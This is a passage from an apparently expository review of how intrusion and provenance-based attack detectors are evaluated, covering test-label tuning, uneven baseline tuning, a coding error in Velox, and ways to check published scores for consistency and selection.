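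The last column measures the effect of changing networks. The two datasets come from different simulated networks but share many attack types. Holding out campaigns had already lowered the random forest's performance, and moving to the other network lowered it only a little further, or not at all on CIC-IDS2018. XGBoost's performance fell much more. In these data, at least for the random forest, most of the apparent failure to generalise comes from the change of campaigns rather than the change of network, although Campos did not match the settings across the experiments.

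### New machines and real attacks

Xiao and colleagues used industrial data to test how provenance detectors perform when the machines, users and attackers change. The data came from two services, one protecting about 5,000 Windows machines and the other about 10,000 Linux cloud servers. The researchers ran the released code for MAGIC, Flash, Orthrus, NodLink and Kairos, after checking that they could reproduce each paper's published results with the code's settings. They repeated each detection ten times and published the averages but not the spread.

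They first staged attacks in two sandboxes (isolated test machines), one for each operating system, and then tested on two real intrusions. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five detectors.

| Training data | Test data | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows sandbox | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.84 |
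| Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.85 |
| Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.64 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| Previous four days on the same server | Cryptocurrency-mining attack on a Linux server | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Four days on the same machine, with the attacker already inside | Information theft on a Windows machine | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.94 |

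Xiao and colleagues summarise the effect of changing platform as a drop of 38 points, but that figure covers only detectors trained on Linux data and tested on Windows data. When the detectors were trained on Windows data and tested on Linux data, the mean rose from 0.51 to 0.64, and four of the five improved. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the Windows data was more varied, so the detectors learned more about benign activity from it. The quality of the training data may therefore matter as much as whether it comes from the same kind of machine.

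In both real attacks, NodLink was the only detector with an AUROC above 0.65. It identified unusual command lines, including the encoded ones that the mining attackers used to hide their instructions. In the mining case it caught 86% of the malicious nodes, but it also raised nearly 40,000 false alarms. Orthrus had an AUROC of 0.64 and found nine of more than 31,000 malicious nodes, with nine false alarms. An analyst might well prefer Orthrus's 18 alerts to NodLink's tens of thousands, but relying on them would be risky, because another tally of the same attack by the same researchers shows no correct alerts and six false ones for Orthrus.

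Some detectors also raised many false alarms when there was no attack. The researchers trained on one day of logs from a Windows machine whose activity changed daily and tested on the following week. MAGIC, Flash and NodLink each flagged more than 23% of the benign items, while Orthrus flagged less than 1% and Kairos less than 12%. About half of the false alarms from MAGIC and Flash concerned activities that were rare in the training data, such as a Windows system process running more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. A longer validation period would help with some of these, but user behaviour would keep changing.

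These results come from a few machines and two real attacks. The researchers found candidate attacks with their own rule-based system, so the data omit intrusions that evade such rules. The study also can't show how much of any gap between published and industrial scores is selection inflation, because it compares different data and often different measures. Measuring selection inflation takes a paired comparison like Moon and colleagues', detecting a leaky split takes a different split of the same recording, and measuring the effect of a new environment takes new recordings. A team that gets poor results on its own network can't tell from those results alone which of these causes is responsible.

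### Benchmarks that are easier than real networks

The recordings used for testing can raise every score, including the median over seeds. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu et al., 2025) examines the data used to test detectors on individual computers. As Bilot and Pasquier summarise it, the DARPA recordings contain synthetic benign activity, which is easier to classify correctly, and attacks that are too conspicuous, which are easier to catch. A researcher could therefore follow every rule about test labels and still report a score that the detector could not reach on a real network.

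Guerra and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' analysis to clean the E3 recordings. In CADETS, they excluded the nodes affected by a known collection error from scoring. In THEIA, they kept only the last stable stretch, because someone had changed the settings of the program generating the artificial workload. On all four E3 recordings in their main comparison, the simple list of known program names and paths matched or beat the selected learned detectors on important measures at a preset threshold. The attackers' programs often stood out by name alone, which fits the complaint about conspicuous attacks.

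Unfamiliar activity is much more common on a real machine than in benchmark recordings. Xiao and colleagues calculated, for each process, the share of its log entries that had no precedent in earlier data. In the DARPA E3 recordings, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar entries. On a real host, only about 65% did, and about one process in five had only unfamiliar entries. A list of known programs explicitly treats novelty as suspicious, and many learned detectors do so in effect. Such detectors would raise far more false alarms on that host than their benchmark scores suggest.

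## How does uneven tuning change which detector appears best?

Uneven tuning can make the worse of two detectors appear better by raising its score more. Researchers seldom tune every detector equally, and they usually put the extra work into their own. If tuning raised both scores by about the same amount, the better detector would still score higher, and a security team choosing between the two might not mind that both published scores were too high.

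### Tuned newcomers and untuned baselines

A paper that introduces a detector normally compares it with several earlier ones, called baselines. The researchers have often spent months trying different settings for their own detector. For the baselines, they may use the settings in the released code or copy the scores from the earlier papers. Bilot and Pasquier list this among nine shortcomings of provenance research, saying that researchers typically tune their own system extensively and leave the baselines untuned. They don't count the papers that do this, so it is a judgement, but they made it after reimplementing eight published detectors.

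Uneven tuning doesn't require bad faith. According to Bilot, a fair comparison requires researchers to reproduce other people's systems, often with code or details missing, and prepare datasets that need 100 to 500 GB of memory. The experiments behind *Sometimes Simpler is Better* took more than 453 days of computation. Researchers with deadlines have little reason to spend weeks improving a competing detector's results.

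Released settings may also fit a new comparison badly, because the original researchers chose them for their own data, labels and scoring rule. Kairos, for instance, flags time windows, so rerunning it with its released settings and scoring it node by node tests it on a task its designers did not tune it for.

Copied scores can instead favour the older detector, if the earlier researchers chose their checkpoint with test labels and the newcomers did not. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the newcomers' paper is then hard to publish, since its score may fall below the inflated ones it has to beat. This gives researchers an incentive to tune on the test data too.

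### The mixed comparison on CADETS and THEIA

Moon and colleagues scored the same forty models with and without test-label selection, and their results show how much uneven treatment can matter. The table pairs their mean ADP scores for Orthrus and Velox in all four possible ways. "Label-free" means the checkpoint from the final training pass.

| Checkpoint rule | Orthrus, CADETS E3 | Velox, CADETS E3 | Orthrus, THEIA E3 | Velox, THEIA E3 |
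|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels for both | 0.526 | 0.334 | 0.565 | 0.755 |
| Label-free for both | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.274 | 0.423 |
| Test labels for Velox only | 0.280 | 0.334 | 0.274 | 0.755 |
| Test labels for Orthrus only | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.565 | 0.423 |

On CADETS, Orthrus scores higher than Velox whenever both are selected by the same rule. But Orthrus selected without test data scores 0.280, below the 0.334 of Velox selected on test data. Choosing Orthrus's checkpoint by its error on benign validation data gives 0.297, which is still lower. On THEIA, Velox scores higher under either shared rule, but Velox selected without test data scores 0.423, below the 0.565 of Orthrus selected on test data.

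The weaker detector overtakes the stronger one when its selection inflation is larger than the honest gap between them. On CADETS the honest gap is 0.10, and the weaker detector, Velox, has an inflation of 0.155. On THEIA the gap is 0.15, and the weaker detector, Orthrus, has an inflation of 0.29. In both cases, the detectors are treated differently only in how one of seven already trained checkpoints is chosen. A researcher who also tunes one detector's learning rate, network width and threshold has far more room to change the order.

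Removing test-label selection did not change the order of Orthrus and Velox on either machine, as Moon and colleagues stress, but it did shrink the leads. On CADETS, Orthrus leads by 0.19 when both detectors use test labels and by 0.10 when neither does. On THEIA, Velox's lead shrinks from 0.19 to 0.15.

The order of the detectors on CADETS is also uncertain. Even with forty models of each, the published intervals for the two label-free means imply a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.21 for the gap of 0.10. With five models each, which is more typical, the weaker detector would come out ahead about one time in four (a rough estimate that treats the averages as normally distributed). Chance alone could therefore reverse the order in a comparison that small, and unequal tuning adds a bias.

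### Velox against more complex detectors

*Sometimes Simpler is Better*, by Bilot and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to remove uneven tuning from comparisons in provenance detection. They put eight published detectors into one framework with shared data and labels, built new variants by combining and removing components, and tuned the hyperparameters of both the variants and the baselines.

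One variant was Velox. It sees only the text that describes an event's two nodes, such as file paths and command lines. It has no graph network and no memory of earlier events, both of which Orthrus has. Bilot and colleagues report that this simple network reached state-of-the-art detection on five of seven DARPA datasets, and that it ran faster and with less memory. (Bilot and Pasquier's later article counts nine datasets in the evaluation.)

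Velox, a simple detector, caught up with more complex ones in a comparison meant to tune them all equally. This is what we would expect if the complex detectors' earlier gains came partly from extra tuning, as the complaint about untuned baselines suggests. But the same result would appear if the recordings were so easy that mediocre detectors did as well as good ones, and there are also reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair.

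PIDSMaker's shared procedure gives every detector equal access to the test labels, because it picks each detector's checkpoint by its test ADP, as Moon and colleagues found. The claim about Velox also rests on the best of five runs. The comparison therefore belongs in the "test labels for both" row of the table above. Bilot and Pasquier report near-perfect ADP for both Orthrus and Velox on CADETS E3, so some of the apparent tie may arise because ADP cannot exceed 1.0.

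Velox may also have been tuned more than its rivals. It came from a broad search over combinations of components, whereas each baseline had a fixed design. If the researchers chose Velox for its scores on the same recordings, choosing the architecture was itself a form of tuning, and an equal search over learning rates and network widths does not make up for it.

A programming error gave Velox a further advantage. Velox handles events in batches, and when a node occurs several times in a batch, the code is meant to average the copies of its input vector. Moon and colleagues found that the released code instead averaged the copies from events in which the node was the source, added the copies from events in which it was the destination, and then divided by only the number of destination copies. If the node's vector is x and it occurs d times as a destination, the network receives (x + dx)/d,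 which is (1 + 1/d)x instead of x. The vector is doubled for a node with one incoming event and multiplied by 1.1 for a node with ten. The supposedly simple network thus received information about the graph, because the scaling depended on each node's number of incoming events.

Moon and colleagues trained forty pairs of models with and without the error. On CADETS, the repair lowered mean ADP by 0.376 (95% interval 0.269 to 0.472). The repaired Velox scores 0.179, so the released version must have scored about 0.55, roughly twice Orthrus's 0.280. Velox therefore clearly beats Orthrus on CADETS with the released code but probably loses to it with the repaired code. Tuning both detectors equally would not have revealed this. On THEIA, the repair made no clear difference to the same word2vec version.

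Simple networks nevertheless remain competitive on the five DARPA recordings for which Moon and colleagues give label-free scores for both Velox and Orthrus. The repaired Velox leads on three (THEIA E3, THEIA E5 and CLEARSCOPE E5) and Orthrus on two. With hashed file paths in place of word2vec, the repaired Velox also ranks the CADETS attacks perfectly. However, the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that text attributes alone explain Velox's original results.

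### A list of known programs

Guerra and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, an allowlist of known program names and paths. It has no learning rate, seed, checkpoint or threshold to choose, so it gives the same answer every time and can't gain an advantage from extra tuning. If learned detectors can't beat it, either they need better tuning or the benchmark measures little beyond the ability to spot unfamiliar names.

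Guerra and colleagues compared the list with Velox, Orthrus, MAGIC and their own detector, Theseus. All the detectors shared the same labels, which mark only processes, and the learned ones shared a threshold rule. For the baselines, they used released settings where these existed and tried a limited range of alternatives around them, none of which changed the overall conclusions. The table compares the list with the learned detector with the highest mean F1 on each recording.

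| Recording (E3) | F1, allowlist | F1, best learned detector | Precision, allowlist | Precision, same learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) | 0.429 | 0.883 |
| FIVEDIRECTIONS | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| TRACE | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| THEIA | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) | 0.177 | 0.605 |

The allowlist has the highest F1 on every recording, but on most recordings all the detectors scored poorly. On CADETS, the allowlist's F1 and precision imply that it found about 1% of the labelled attack processes. Velox found even fewer, but 88% of its alerts were correct, compared with 43% of the allowlist's. A team that only wants a reliable first alarm would prefer Velox on CADETS.

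The list's lead also depends on the cautious threshold, since Theseus beats the list on THEIA at a lower one. On TRACE, Velox's F1 rises from zero to 0.162 when its threshold drops to 0.3 times the preset value. That beats the list's 0.107, but with a false-positive rate of 0.26% against 0.03%. Choosing 0.3 required the test labels, so the result isn't a reason to install Velox, but it does show that some of the learned detectors rank attacks better than their F1 at the preset threshold suggests.

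An allowlist is also a weak defence on its own, because it would miss attackers who use only programs already on the machine, a technique known as "living off the land". It is useful in a comparison as a minimum standard, which the learned detectors often failed to meet.

Even this careful study shows how hard it is to treat one's own detector like the others. Theseus can take counts of each node's connections as extra inputs. The main comparison uses them on CADETS, FIVEDIRECTIONS and TRACE but not on THEIA, and each time this choice gives the higher average precision. The difference is large on THEIA, where average precision is 0.551 without the counts and 0.312 with them. The researchers may have made the choice using their validation attacks. They also did not adopt at least one change that would have helped on THEIA, where leaving out process-creation events raised average precision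 to 0.650.

Theseus's lead in ranking does not depend on this choice, because its score of 0.312 is still far above the 0.088 of MAGIC, the best baseline. Its lead at the preset threshold is less secure. With the extra inputs, its Matthews correlation, a summary of hits and errors on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, falls from 0.306 to 0.112, only slightly above Velox's 0.102.

### Tuning every model on the test data

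Most researchers agree that comparing a model tuned on the test data with one tuned on separate data is unfair. They disagree more about what happens when every model is tuned on the test data. Textbooks prohibit this, but Fregonara and colleagues point out that it is already common in image and language research. The official PyTorch example for the ImageNet image dataset keeps the checkpoint that does best on the same images used for reporting, and the papers on the language models BERT and RoBERTa report results on the data used to select the models. If this practice harms comparisons, many published rankings are suspect.

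They tested this directly with their 36,000 image and text models, which cover eight designs for each of five tasks. They first tuned all eight designs on validation data and ranked them by accuracy. They then tuned one design at a time on the test data, left the others tuned on validation data, and checked whether that design overtook any of them. Finally, they tuned all eight on the test data and ranked them again. All rankings use averages over 30 runs.

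| Task | Honest gap between best and second-best design (points) | Gain of second-best design from test tuning (points) | Designs that overtake a rival when only they are test-tuned | Designs that overtake a rival when all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.34 | 0.72 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 0.54 | 1.57 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.27 | 1.18 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
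| CoLA | 1.25 | 0.57 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

When only one design in a comparison had access to the test data, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, the second-best design would have taken first place, because its gain was larger than the best design's lead. Fregonara and colleagues also cite an audit of drug-property leaderboards in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks.

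When every design had the same access to the test set, only two of the 40 moved up, each by one place. The designs that swapped places differed by 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA, far less than their scores varied between runs. The best design stayed the same on all five tasks. Test tuning raised the designs' scores by nearly the same amount, since the models all gained from the same quirks of the test set. In many runs it changed nothing. This happened in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because the validation data had picked the same configuration.

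This seems to be good evidence for their main conclusion that a ranking of equally test-tuned models can still be informative. They propose that researchers who must compare against test-tuned results should tune the same way and openly report it. They do not recommend test-tuning otherwise, because the scores are still too high.

Their other reassurance is weaker. It is that the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases, and 1.25 times as large in the worst. But run-to-run variation goes in both directions, so averaging over more runs shrinks it, by a factor of about 5.5 for 30 runs. Averaging doesn't remove inflation, which is always upward. This is how 18 designs could overtake a rival in the averages even though the inflation was usually smaller than the spread of single runs.

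Eight designs form 28 pairs. Tuning every design on the test data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 pairs per run, depending on the task, while repeating the whole procedure on a new split without test tuning changed the order of 2.5 to 7.2. The choice of a single split and seed therefore changed the ranking more than test tuning did, provided that all the models were tuned that way, which matters when reading a paper with only one run per model.

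### How far this carries over to intrusion detection

Orthrus and Velox keep their order, which fits the findings on images and text, as does a slightly longer ranking on CADETS. Under test-label selection, Moon and colleagues' scores put OCR-APT first (0.69), followed by NodLink (0.59), Orthrus and Velox, and the label-free scores give the same order. However, NodLink's average comes from only five widely varying models, and OCR-APT uses attack labels in its training. NodLink's gap behind OCR-APT also appears to be much larger without test labels (0.37) than with them (0.10).

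The ranking changed because test tuning inflated the detectors' scores by very different amounts. Without test labels, OCR-APT lost nothing and NodLink lost nearly half its score. When all detectors are test-tuned, a weaker detector overtakes a stronger one if its extra inflation is larger than the gap between their scores without test tuning. In RTE, the hardest task in Fregonara and colleagues' study, the designs gained between 1.3 and 2.8 points out of 100, so their inflation differed by at most 1.5 points. Among provenance detectors, the difference can be 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking can still survive a difference that large, but only with much larger gaps between the untuned scores or some luck.

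Relative to run-to-run noise, inflation looks misleadingly similar in both fields. For Orthrus and Velox on CADETS and THEIA, it is about 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard deviation between trained models, estimated from the published intervals, and the ratios for the language tasks are much the same. The match is loose because Fregonara and colleagues' variation also includes new data splits, while the provenance detectors always face the same attacks. But test selection roughly doubled the detectors' scores, whereas the language models' scores rose by a point or two. Inflation no larger than the noise is little reassurance for the detectors, because their noise is nearly as large as their scores.

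Part of the explanation is that a DARPA recording contains few attacks, so there is more room for luck than with thousands of labelled sentences, and which detector benefits is partly due to chance.

Fregonara and colleagues' random search never used one result to choose the next configuration, whereas detector developers usually change an input or a threshold rule after seeing what failed. Since 2018, developers have based many such decisions on the same few DARPA attacks, including what kind of architecture to build. Experiments with fixed designs cannot measure the effect of these decisions.

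Image research offers some evidence that rankings can survive repeated use of the same test set. Fregonara and colleagues cite studies that collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of use. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones, but the models ranked in the same order. Those benchmarks have thousands of test images, however, so it is unclear whether a ranking based on three attacks would hold up as well. Repeating the test for DARPA's machines would require staging new attacks on them.

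New attacks would also differ in ways that new photographs do not, because attackers choose them. Existing results already give reason to doubt that a ranking from one environment holds in another. In Moon and colleagues' label-free scores, NodLink has a higher mean ADP than Orthrus on CADETS E3 (0.32 against 0.28), but on THEIA E3 NodLink scores 0.00 and Orthrus 0.27. NodLink's lead on CADETS may be luck, since its five models varied widely there. Rankings can also differ between studies of the same recording. On CADETS, Guerra and colleagues found Velox slightly ahead of Orthrus (ADP 0.87 against 0.80), while Moon and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different labels and data splits, and Guerra and colleagues ran Velox through PIDSMaker, so the programming error may have helped it.

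Equal treatment without test labels is harder to define for detectors than for image and text models. Fregonara and colleagues could tune every design on labelled validation data. Provenance detectors usually have only benign validation data, and a rule based on benign error may suit one detector better than another. Moon and colleagues show this on CADETS with detectors that see only the type of each node. When the checkpoint with the lowest benign error is used, the graph network has a large lead over the linear one. At the final pass the two averages are close, with the linear network slightly ahead. The benign-error rule had picked the first checkpoint for six of the ten linear models, before they had learned much. The linear network still contained the programming error, so the example is weak evidence about which architecture is better. But neither rule uses labels and both treat the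 two detectors identically, so a researcher could follow either one and report a very different gap.

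## What can a paper's numbers reveal about tuning on the test data?

A reader who doubts a published comparison often has only the paper, but can still check whether its numbers are consistent and look for signs in the text that the researchers used the test labels. With the code and some computing time, the reader can also retrain the detector several times and see where the published score falls among the new ones. Each check sometimes flags papers whose researchers did nothing wrong, so the reader needs to know how often that happens.

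### Do the counts fit one another?

Precision, recall and F1 are all calculated from the same few counts, which a reader can often recover from the reported scores. Correct alerts can't outnumber total alerts. Accuracy must lie between the share of attack items caught and the share of benign items passed, because it is a weighted average of the two. F1 must match the precision and recall, so a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60 give an F1 of 0.69.

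The F1 check can wrongly suggest an error when a paper reports averages over several runs. Suppose one run has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30, and another has 0.70 and 0.90. The average precision is 0.80 and the average recall is 0.60, which give an F1 of 0.69, but the two runs' F1 scores average 0.62. Reporting 0.62 beside those averages is correct.

ThreaTrace fails a simpler check on CADETS E3. Its own evaluation gives a recall of 1.000, and its label list marks 12,852 nodes in the test data. Under the ordinary definition of recall, it must have found at least 12,846 of them. But Moon and colleagues counted only 994 alerts, which can't give a recall above 0.08.

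The scoring rule explains this, because it also counts attack nodes within two steps of a detected one as detected and ignores false alarms within two steps of any attack node.

| | Ordinary counting | ThreaTrace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 7 | 12,847 |
| Counted as false alarms | 987 | 843 |
| Total | 994 | 13,690 |
| Precision | 0.007 | 0.938 |

The rule credits the detector with 12,840 nodes that raised no alert and removes 144 false alarms. This multiplies precision by about 130 with the longer list of labels, but only by four with the much shorter list used for Orthrus. With the shorter list, the same alerts have a precision of 0.009 under ordinary counting and 0.037 under ThreaTrace's rule.

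This mismatch reveals the scoring rule but is not evidence of tuning on the test data. ThreaTrace's code does use test labels, but the counts would disagree in the same way if it did not. MAGIC's code also uses the test labels, to set the threshold, yet its numbers are consistent. Its released model raises 13,575 alerts on CADETS with a precision of 0.944, which implies about 12,815 correct alerts. Its recall of 0.998 on 12,846 labelled nodes implies about 12,820, which agrees within rounding.

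MAGIC's results hint at tuning on the test data, but only when several runs are compared. When Moon and colleagues retrained it five times, recall was 0.998 every time, while the number of alerts ranged from 13,637 to 18,342. With a threshold fixed in advance, recall would normally vary from model to model. It stayed constant here because the code targets a recall of at least 0.9976 on this recording. But constant recall can have other causes. ThreaTrace's recall also hardly changed between runs, because its generous scoring rule kept it close to 1.

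### Software that tests whether scores are possible

When a test set contains few attacks, many scores are impossible. The careful labels mark 46 attack nodes in CADETS E3, so recall from a single run must be a multiple of 1/46. It can be 0.54 (25 nodes) or 0.57 (26 nodes), but not 0.55 or 0.56. Of the 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00, 54 are impossible, so checking for them would catch about half of random misprints. With ThreaTrace's 12,852 labelled nodes, every two-decimal value is possible, so the check would catch none.

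Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe *mlscorecheck*, a free Python package that automates such tests. The user enters the reported scores, the precision to which the paper rounded them, and details of the experiment, such as the numbers of attack and benign items. For a single test set, the package checks whether any combination of correct detections and correct rejections would produce all the scores at once.

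Their example has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, with an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. These scores pass the check, since 81 correct detections and 850 correct rejections produce them. If the accuracy is 0.8474 instead, the scores fail, because 932 correct answers out of 1,100 give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482. The original scores also fail if the user wrongly enters 110 positive items, since 81% of 110 is not a whole number.

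Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe the method behind the package in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. They stress that it has no false positives in the statistical sense, because a failed check proves that either the scores or the assumed details of the experiment are wrong. A reader who wrongly guesses a detail missing from the paper being checked can still conclude that correct scores are wrong.

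Their earlier work on software that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs shows how easily this could happen. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the black area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers scored all the pixels and others scored only the disc, usually without saying which. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores from 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores were impossible under either assumption, and every other score was possible under only one. A reader who tried just one assumption would have rejected many correct scores.

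Reported scores can sometimes reveal a flawed experiment. One study predicted premature births from 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. It reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) of 0.9733, averaged over five folds. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of dividing the recordings into five folds, and none could produce these scores. The scores were possible with 244 positive recordings, the number after the researchers had added artificial ones resembling the originals. This suggests that artificial recordings ended up in the test data. Another team had reached the same conclusion by rebuilding the methods of this paper and ten others.

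The check worked because the flaw changed the number of test items, but selecting a configuration using the test labels leaves that number unchanged. A researcher who tries 50 configurations and reports the best one still reports a score that the detector achieved. Its precision, recall and F1 therefore agree with each other, and consistency software cannot detect this kind of tuning.

The package also doesn't cover the scores that matter most in provenance research. As described in 2023, it handles 20 scores calculated from the counts of hits and misses, but not ranking measures such as AUROC and ADP. When a paper averages scores over folds or datasets, the package can test only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy, so it can't test precision averaged over several runs.

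Reported results often fail consistency checks in neighbouring fields, and many of these failures are probably harmless. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, applied an older tool to 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. The papers gave too few details to check 715 results, and 262 (15%) of the other 1,741 were inconsistent. An inconsistency may just be a number copied wrongly, and Kovács and Fazekas warn that this older tool can reject correct results because it ignores averaging. In their own sample of ten highly cited papers on skin images, three were unsuitable for testing and two passed. Three had a few impossible scores that might be typing errors, and two had more serious problems, though in one of these an unusual way of weighting the classes explained the mismatch.

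### Where does the published score fall among reruns?

Retraining a detector gives more direct evidence about whether the reported score was selected. Suppose the reruns average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the paper reports 0.90, two standard deviations higher. If scores are normally distributed, a single run gets that high about 2% of the time, and a researcher who reports the best of several runs needs about 30 of them for an even chance of reaching 0.90.

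The 2% is too low a figure for the rate of false alarms, for two reasons. With only five reruns, the average and standard deviation are themselves uncertain, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 7%. Scores may also be far from normal. In the earlier example modelled on Velox, where most runs score 0.05 and the rest 0.70, the higher score is exactly two standard deviations above the mean, yet one run in five reaches it. (No distribution can make this more frequent than one in five.)

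Comparing ranks avoids assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Suppose the researchers fixed the configuration in advance and ran it once, and a reader reruns it k times in the same way. All k + 1 runs are equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the original beats every rerun is 1/(k + 1). If the researchers instead reported the best of n runs, there are n + k runs, and the chance that the published score beats every rerun is n/(n + k).

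| Reruns | One unselected run beats them all | Best of 5 beats them all | Best of 20 beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 19 | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 99 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

If a paper reports a single unselected run, its score has a one in six chance of beating five reruns. A reader might start with a 25% suspicion that the paper reported the best of 20 runs, and otherwise assume it reported a single run. If the published score beats all five reruns, that suspicion should rise to about 62%, which is a real increase but far from proof.

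More reruns lower the rate of false alarms, but they also make a selected score less likely to beat every one of them. With many reruns, it is better to check whether the original score is near the top than whether it is the highest. With 99 reruns, an unselected original ranks in the top five of the 100 scores 5% of the time, and the best of 20 runs does so 61% of the time.

Moon and colleagues retrained three released detectors with each detector's own code, labels and scoring rule, which allows a small test with real data. The table gives the precision of the resulting alerts. Recall was almost constant across these runs, so precision is a fair basis for comparison.

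| Detector and recording | Released model | Five retrained models | Place of released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, CADETS E3 | 0.944 | 0.699, 0.811, 0.894, 0.931, 0.940 | 1st of 6 |
| ThreaTrace, CADETS E3 | 0.938 | 0.701, 0.705, 0.755, 0.819, 0.838 | 1st of 6 |
| Flash, CADETS E3 | 0.928 | 0.816, 0.822, 0.822, 0.889, 0.987 | 2nd of 6 |
| Flash, THEIA E3 | 0.989 | 0.739, 0.740, 0.946, 0.949, 0.963 | 1st of 6 |

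None of the four rows proves anything alone, but together they are harder to attribute to luck. If each released model had been picked at random from its six, the chance of three first places and a second place, or better, would be 5 in 1,296, or about 0.4%.

Selection is only one possible reason. The original researchers may have used different software versions, and a group that trains several models may naturally release its best one. Moon and colleagues found no use of test labels in Flash's code, but the code doesn't record how many models the researchers trained before choosing which to publish.

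Reruns can also hide selection. The released code for MAGIC and ThreaTrace uses test labels, so comparing reruns with the published results can reveal only selection beyond what the code already does. ThreaTrace's code keeps retraining until precision on the test data exceeds 0.7, and two of the five retrained models had precision of 0.701 and 0.705. Scores bunched just above a round number can result from such a rule. But MAGIC has no such rule, and one of its models scored 0.699, so two or three scores near a round number may also be a coincidence.

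### Looking at several papers together

A reader can look for a pattern across a field even when each paper has few reruns. If a published result wasn't selected for being high, it will be above the median of its reruns about half the time, and exactly half if the number of reruns is odd and there are no ties. If someone reruns eight detectors whose published results weren't selected, the chance that all eight results are above their medians is 1 in 256. The chance is about 4% for seven or more, and about 14% for six or more.

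This sign test needs very few reruns per paper, but it can easily miss selection that affects only some papers. Suppose four of the eight papers report the best of five runs and the other four report a single run. Each best-of-five score has a 97% chance of being above the median of a large set of reruns, but the chance that all eight scores are above their medians is only about 6%.

The figure of 1 in 256 also assumes that the eight comparisons are independent, which they rarely are. If one team reruns all eight detectors in a single framework, one change to the data or labels can lower all eight results. A programming error can also lower one detector's result, as in the faulty version of ThreaTrace that raised an alert on every node.

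Publication can produce the same pattern without any tuning. If many groups each train one model once, and conferences accept only the papers with high scores, the accepted scores will tend to be above their rerun medians. This makes little difference to a security team, since the published scores are too high either way. But it means a significant sign test can't show that researchers tuned on the test data, let alone which ones did.

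### Signs in the text

Some papers contain hints about how the researchers chose their configuration. All of them have innocent explanations.

| Sign | How test-label selection could produce it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Settings differ between datasets without a stated rule | The researchers kept whatever scored best on each test set | The machines differ in size or activity, and the paper left out a rule based on benign data |
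| No validation set | Only the test data could guide the choices | The researchers fixed the settings in advance or took them from earlier work |
| A single run with no measure of spread | The run was the best of several | Training was too expensive to repeat |
| An unexplained threshold | The researchers fitted the number to the test scores | The number came from benign data or an earlier project |
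| Baselines score below their own papers | The researchers left the baselines untuned, or the older papers reported optimised results | Another dataset version, a bug in the rerun, or a lucky seed in the older paper |

Choosing separate settings for each dataset leaves more room for luck than choosing one setting for all of them. Suppose a researcher tries 12 equally good settings on five datasets, and the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. Picking the best setting for each dataset raises the average score by about 0.08. Picking the one setting with the best average over all five raises it by about 0.04, because good luck on one dataset is partly cancelled by bad luck on another.

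The text of *threaTrace* (2021), the paper in which Su Wang and colleagues introduced the detector, suggests that they tuned it on the test data, and the released code does too. The paper says that the researchers chose five settings by hand "based on the detection and runtime performance" in the experiments. In one of these experiments, each round trains on 100 benign graphs and uses another 25 benign graphs and 25 attack graphs "for validation". The paper reports its results on those same graphs, so they serve as test data, and the experiment has no third set on which the researchers could have measured detection.

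In its favour, the same paper states the basis for one setting. The network's width is about half the number of input features in one of the datasets, so choosing it needs no labels. The paper also reports that two of its baselines scored almost the same as in their original papers, so a reader who looked only at the baselines would have found nothing to question.

Single runs are a poor sign of test-label selection, at least in the nine provenance detectors whose code Moon and colleagues read. Six of the nine releases had only one trained model per dataset. These included three of the four detectors that the audit cleared (Flash, NodLink and CAPTAIN) but only two of the four that it faulted (MAGIC and ThreaTrace). Nine detectors are too few to show that single runs are generally more common among cleared detectors, but this sample gives no reason to treat a single run as a warning.

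Even if one setting is chosen without the test data, others may have been tuned on it. NodLink sets its threshold from benign training scores, but according to Moon and colleagues, its developers chose five hyperparameters using results on the DARPA recordings.

### Baselines that score below their own papers

When an older detector really does score lower in a new paper than in its original one, the printed numbers don't show which paper is at fault. The new paper may have neglected the older detector, or the original paper may have published an optimised result.

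A small shortfall from a baseline's original score also means very little. If both papers ran the detector once, without any selection, the baseline would still score below its original half the time. With four baselines, all four would score below their originals one time in 16. A shortfall is informative only when it's large compared with the spread between runs, which many papers don't report.

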